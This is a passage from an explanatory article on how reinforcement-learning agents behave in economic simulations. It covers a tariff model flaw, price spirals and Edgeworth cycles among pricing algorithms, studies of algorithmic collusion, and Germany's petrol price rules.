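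One experiment used trained policies but made all the other regions impose a fixed tariff on one randomly chosen region. Across 1,000 runs per condition, that region's reward was not significantly different from its reward with no tariffs. A follow-up experiment fixed trade at a high level, where tariffs should matter most, and compared the highest tariffs with none. The targeted regions' rewards did not change at all, while the regions that imposed the tariffs lost between 0.02% and 6.5% of their own reward.

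Renting and colleagues traced this to how the model calculates consumption, which determines the reward. A tariff reduces the imposing region's consumption of imported goods. But the model calculates the exporter's consumption from the amount of trade before the tariff, so the exporter loses nothing. The model also calculates the tariff revenue but never uses it.

Training therefore gives the policy little basis for choosing a rate. A policy can learn to avoid a tariff that lowers the imposing region's reward by several percent, but errors in the learned values could easily hide a loss of 0.02%. The rate could then vary from year to year or between training runs for no economic reason. Such variation would not be evidence of how governments behave in a trade dispute.

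Smoothing the tariffs would only hide this fault. Renting and colleagues suggest changing the model so that regions can spend their tariff revenue and exporters lose consumption when tariffs leave their goods unsold. A policy would then have a reason to prefer one rate to another. It would make sense to test whether the learned tariffs settle only after that change. Regions might instead keep reacting to one another's rates, a problem that also arises when competing sellers set prices.

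## What happens when learned policies set prices against each other?

When several sellers use pricing software, each seller's price becomes an input to the others' software. Prices can then spiral upwards, rise and fall in cycles, or settle at a high level. In simulations, learning algorithms have produced both cycles and stable high prices without being instructed to cooperate. Prices in some real markets also change often and move in cycles, but it is hard to tell how much learning contributes.

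### A book for $23.7 million

The best-known spiral involved no learning at all. In 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out why by watching the prices for several days. Once a day, one seller set its price to 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other set its own to 1.270589 times that new price. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

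0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second followed with $134.97. A price that rises 27% a day takes about 51 days to climb from $135 to $23.7 million.

Each rule makes sense if the other price stays fixed. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that the second did not own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, so it needed a markup. An upper limit on price would have stopped the spiral, but neither program had one.

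Prices kept rising here because a higher price led to a still higher one, whereas in the tariff example with a single price-setter, a higher price led to a lower one an hour later, so the price alternated. If both sellers had undercut by the first seller's 0.17%, prices would have fallen by about 0.34% a round.

### Why sellers undercut each other and then jump

Real sellers stop undercutting each other before the price reaches zero. At some point, raising the price becomes more profitable than cutting it again, and the rival can then start undercutting from the new level. Economists call this pattern of gradual cuts and sudden increases an Edgeworth cycle.

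Suppose two shops sell the same item, which costs them nothing to supply, and take turns setting a price of 20, 16 or 13 euros. Each has 10 loyal customers who never compare prices. Another 10 people buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table shows what a shop earns.

| Rival's price | Revenue at 20 | Revenue at 16 | Revenue at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 300 | 320 | 260 |
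| 16 | 200 | 240 | 260 |
| 13 | 200 | 160 | 195 |

The best reply to a price of 20 is 16, and the best reply to 16 is 13. But the best reply to 13 is to give up the bargain hunters and charge the loyal customers 20, which restarts the cycle. If either shop kept its price fixed, the other would choose its best reply once and stay there. When both keep responding, prices never settle, and each shop averages 233 euros over the cycle, compared with the 300 it would earn if both stayed at 20.

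These shops look only one step ahead. In 1988, the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that sellers who plan further ahead can also end up in such cycles. These sellers can also hold a steady high price if each expects any cut to start a price war.

### Klein's learning sellers

Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, tested which of these outcomes learning algorithms reach. Two simulated sellers with identical products and no costs take turns setting a price p between 0 and 1. The seller with the lower price sells 1 − p units and the other sells nothing; if their prices match, they split the sales. Their combined profit is highest when both charge 0.5, which earns each seller 0.125 per period.

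Klein uses an Edgeworth cycle as a competitive benchmark, with seven possible prices spaced one sixth apart. The sellers undercut each other from 4/6 down to zero, and then one of them jumps back to 4/6. Over the cycle, each seller earns an average profit of 0.061, and the lower of the two prices averages 0.2.

The sellers learn by Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an estimated value for every price it could charge in reply to every price its rival might have set. With seven possible prices, the table has 49 entries. At first the sellers choose prices at random, but the share of random choices falls to 0.1% halfway through the run and almost to zero by the end. Klein ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 500,000 periods each.

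With seven prices, 667 of the 1,000 runs ended at a fixed price, and neither seller could gain by changing its policy. In 241 of those runs, the price was 0.5. Most of the other 333 runs ended in cycles. With 25 prices, almost every run cycled. The same seller always made the costly jump back to a higher price, while the other took advantage and often earned about 0.125 or more. Real sellers can usually choose any whole number of cents, so the result with 25 prices probably applies to them better.

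Klein reports profits rather than average prices. In *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda repeated the seven-price experiment and grouped the 1,000 runs by their final prices.

| Outcome | Share of runs | Average of both sellers' prices | Average of the cheaper price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 29.5% | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.094 |
| Fixed at 1/3 | 42.0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.110 |
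| Fixed at 1/2 | 25.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Fixed at 2/3 | 3.3% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.111 |

The sellers' prices average about 0.42 across all runs, which is not one of the seven prices they could charge. This average does not show that most runs had a fixed price and others never settled.

In the cycles, the cheaper seller's price averages 0.30, so buyers pay less than at any of the fixed prices, though still about 50% more than in Klein's competitive cycle. Siegieda warns that the cycles do severe harm because their average price is close to the monopoly price of 0.5, but that average includes the price of the more expensive seller, who sells nothing in this model.

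### Why learners can cycle when each would settle alone

Under mild conditions, a Q-learner facing a rival with a fixed policy will find the best reply to it. As Klein explains, this guarantee no longer holds when the rival is also learning, because the best reply keeps changing. The same thing happened to the workers and the government in the tax simulation.

*Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) studies this problem with 100 simulated drivers who repeatedly choose between two roads and a shortcut. If the drivers split evenly between the two roads, each trip takes 1.5 units of time. The shortcut is never slower for any one driver, but if everyone takes it, each trip takes 2 units.

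The drivers never stopped learning, and 1% of their choices stayed random. Their travel times cycled, improving suddenly as many drivers left the shortcut and then gradually worsening as they drifted back. Carissimo and colleagues attribute the cycles to out-of-date estimates. A driver learns only about the route just taken, so someone who last tried a road when it was jammed still avoids it after it has cleared. When the drivers updated their estimates for all three routes at the same rate, the cycles disappeared.

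The old estimates have the same effect as the late readings in the thermostat example, or the old market runs that made the electricity planner overshoot while generators learned to bid. Carissimo and colleagues expect sellers that never stop learning to cycle in the same way, but they did not test this. Klein's cycles, by contrast, continue after learning has practically stopped, because each finished policy reacts to the other's last price. Freezing the policies would therefore end the drivers' cycles but not those of Klein's sellers.

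### Are the simulations too slow and too uniform?

One objection to these results is that Q-learning takes far too long. In the best-known study, by Calvano and colleagues in 2020, it needed about a million periods, or 114 years if prices change hourly. Klein's runs would last 57 years at the same rate. Klein replies that a firm could train its algorithm in a simulator first, though the simulator would have to represent the rival well.

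Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used a version of SAC, which can choose any price within a range and learns about nearby prices at the same time. Two sellers using it reached high prices within 50,000 periods, which is still almost six years if prices are set hourly. Their profits ended up on average about 30% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, with individual runs between 10% and 60%.

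Frick made one seller undercut the other for a single period to test whether the threat of punishment supported these prices. The cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In those cases, the rival responded by cutting its own price, and both prices then gradually rose again. But the share of unprofitable cuts had been 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level, so the 36% figure alone is weak evidence that the sellers had learned to punish. The price paths after the cuts are better evidence.

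PPO was faster still. It got more than 80% of the way to monopoly profit in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices change hourly. But it did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, which a smarter rival could exploit.

None of Frick's runs ended in a cycle once the random variation in prices was switched off. The change of algorithm may not explain the absence of cycles, because the sellers also set their prices at the same time instead of taking turns, and their products were not identical. Faster learning makes high prices more plausible in practice, but these experiments do not show that it makes cycles more plausible.

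Another objection is that simulated sellers usually use the same settings, which competing firms have no reason to do. Among the 100 drivers, a learning rate of about 0.6 gave the lowest average travel times. But if everyone else used 0.6, a single driver did best with about 0.01. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that cycles with high average prices would be evidence that firms had coordinated their settings.

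That claim is too strong, because Klein got similar results when the two sellers had different learning rates, and people produced Edgeworth cycles in laboratory markets in the 1990s with no algorithm to configure.

Differences between sellers affect prices, but not always in the same direction. When Siegieda gave one seller no memory of its rival's price, the cycles disappeared and 74% of runs settled at a price of 1/6, where profits are barely above the competitive benchmark. When one seller remembered its own last price as well as its rival's, only 5% of runs cycled, but 51% ended at the monopoly price.

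Frick also describes work by Asker and colleagues in which sellers used basic economics to estimate what every other price would have earned. Those sellers learned much faster, and their prices typically fell to the competitive level. As with the drivers, cooperation was harder to sustain when the sellers learned about options they had not chosen.

### How often do real sellers change their prices?

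German petrol stations changed their prices four or five times a day in 2014 and about 18 times a day by early 2024, according to *Competition conditions in the refining and wholesale of fuels* (2025), a report by Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt. By early 2026, stations were changing prices more than 20 times a day, and prices went through seven or eight Edgeworth cycles a day.

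These counts do not show which stations use algorithms, or whether the algorithms learn. Assad and colleagues, whose study Klein and Frick both discuss, used changes in pricing behaviour to infer when German stations had adopted pricing software. Margins rose by 28% on average where two competing stations had both adopted it, but did not change significantly where only one had. The increase was gradual, which is consistent with the algorithms learning but does not prove that they did.

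For online shops, the most detailed evidence is older. In *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson tracked 1,641 best-selling products in 2014 and 2015. They identified 543 sellers whose prices followed a target, such as the lowest price on offer, so closely that software was probably setting them. Prices were significantly more volatile on products with such sellers. But sellers may be more likely to use software where prices already change often, so this does not show that the software caused the volatility. Following a target also requires only a fixed rule, like those the two booksellers used.

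Raw counts of price changes can also overstate how often sellers change their prices. In a minute-by-minute check of five products, 40% of price changes came within a minute of the previous one. Many of these were probably not decisions by sellers, because a new price could take up to 15 minutes to reach all of Amazon's computers, and the old price sometimes reappeared in the meantime.

### Steady prices can be the expensive ones

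By every measure in the second section, a price fixed at 0.5 is perfectly smooth. In Klein's model it is also the monopoly price, and the threat of a price war keeps it there. Klein showed this by forcing one seller to cut its price in the 241 runs that had settled at 0.5. The other seller responded with cuts of its own, the first seller lost more than it had gained, and after a few periods both were back at 0.5. An authority that saw only the steady price would have to test the algorithms themselves to detect any of this.

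To steady petrol prices, Germany has since 1 April 2026 allowed stations to raise their prices only once a day, at noon, though they can still cut them at any time. Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins*, found that the rule reduced the number of daily price cycles from seven or eight to one. But the margin on petrol, after taxes and wholesale costs, rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre. The margin on diesel did not change significantly.

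The rule is a holding time that applies only to price increases. A station that raises its price too little at noon has to wait a day to correct the mistake, which gives it a reason to set the price higher. Jung and colleagues also note that predictable prices may make it easier for stations to coordinate without an agreement.

The study covers only the two weeks on either side of the change, soon after a war had disrupted the oil market, and it had no unaffected stations for comparison. The effect also weakened over time. The results are a good reason not to assume that calmer prices will be lower, but they can't show the rule's long-run effect.

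Prices can even be on their way down to the competitive level and still earn firms extra profit, if they fall slowly enough. Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, modelled two firms that choose how fast their algorithms learn. Each algorithm charges either a high or a low price and gradually shifts towards whichever earns more. In their example, a firm's profits are:

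| Own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | −3 |
| Low | 9 | −1 |

The low price always earns more, so both algorithms end up charging it, whatever their speed. But switching to it gains only 1 against a high-priced rival and 2 against a low-priced one. The sooner one firm switches, the more its rival's algorithm gains from switching, and the faster it learns to do so. Let x be the probability that firm A charges the high price and y the same for firm B. Firm B's algorithm then follows

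dy/dt = −(γ/2)·(2 − x)

where γ is its learning rate. A fall in x therefore makes y fall faster.

If both firms start by charging the high price 90% of the time and both have a learning rate of γ = 1, they stop charging it after 1.2 units of time. Halving both learning rates doubles this time to 2.4 and, with the discounting used in the paper, raises each firm's average profit from about 2.5 to 4.2.

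Without an agreement, firms have much less incentive to slow down. If the rival's learning rate is 1, a firm does best with a rate of about 0.91. If switching gains more against a high-priced rival than against a low-priced one, as it may in other markets, each firm always prefers to learn faster. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues therefore show that slow learning can be profitable, but not that firms generally choose it. Their warning to regulators is still useful, because an algorithm can overcharge customers for a long time even if it is certain to reach the competitive price eventually.

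### Who loses when prices keep changing?

In the two-shop example, people who compare prices pay 14 euros on average over the cycle, while loyal customers pay 16.33. Everyone would pay more if both shops stayed at 20, so the cycle is not bad for buyers as a group. Its benefits go mostly to those with the time and information to find the lower price.

The Bundeskartellamt found that German drivers had become less likely to fill up during a dip in the price, and warned that frequent price changes made it harder to compare stations. A price that a driver looks up at home may have changed by the time they reach the pump. Amazon shoppers could have a similar problem, because when an old price briefly reappeared, they could not add the item to their basket at that price.

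A predictable cycle helps only people who can choose when to buy. Under the noon rule, German petrol is cheapest from about 7 am until noon and most expensive from noon to 4 pm. A commuter can plan around this, but someone on a long journey may have to fill up in the afternoon, and the extra cost of buying at the wrong time is larger than it was before the rule.

Sellers can lose too. When one of Siegieda's sellers had a longer memory, few cycles remained. In those cycles, that seller earned 0.132 per period and its rival earned 0.059, slightly less than a seller earns in Klein's competitive cycle.
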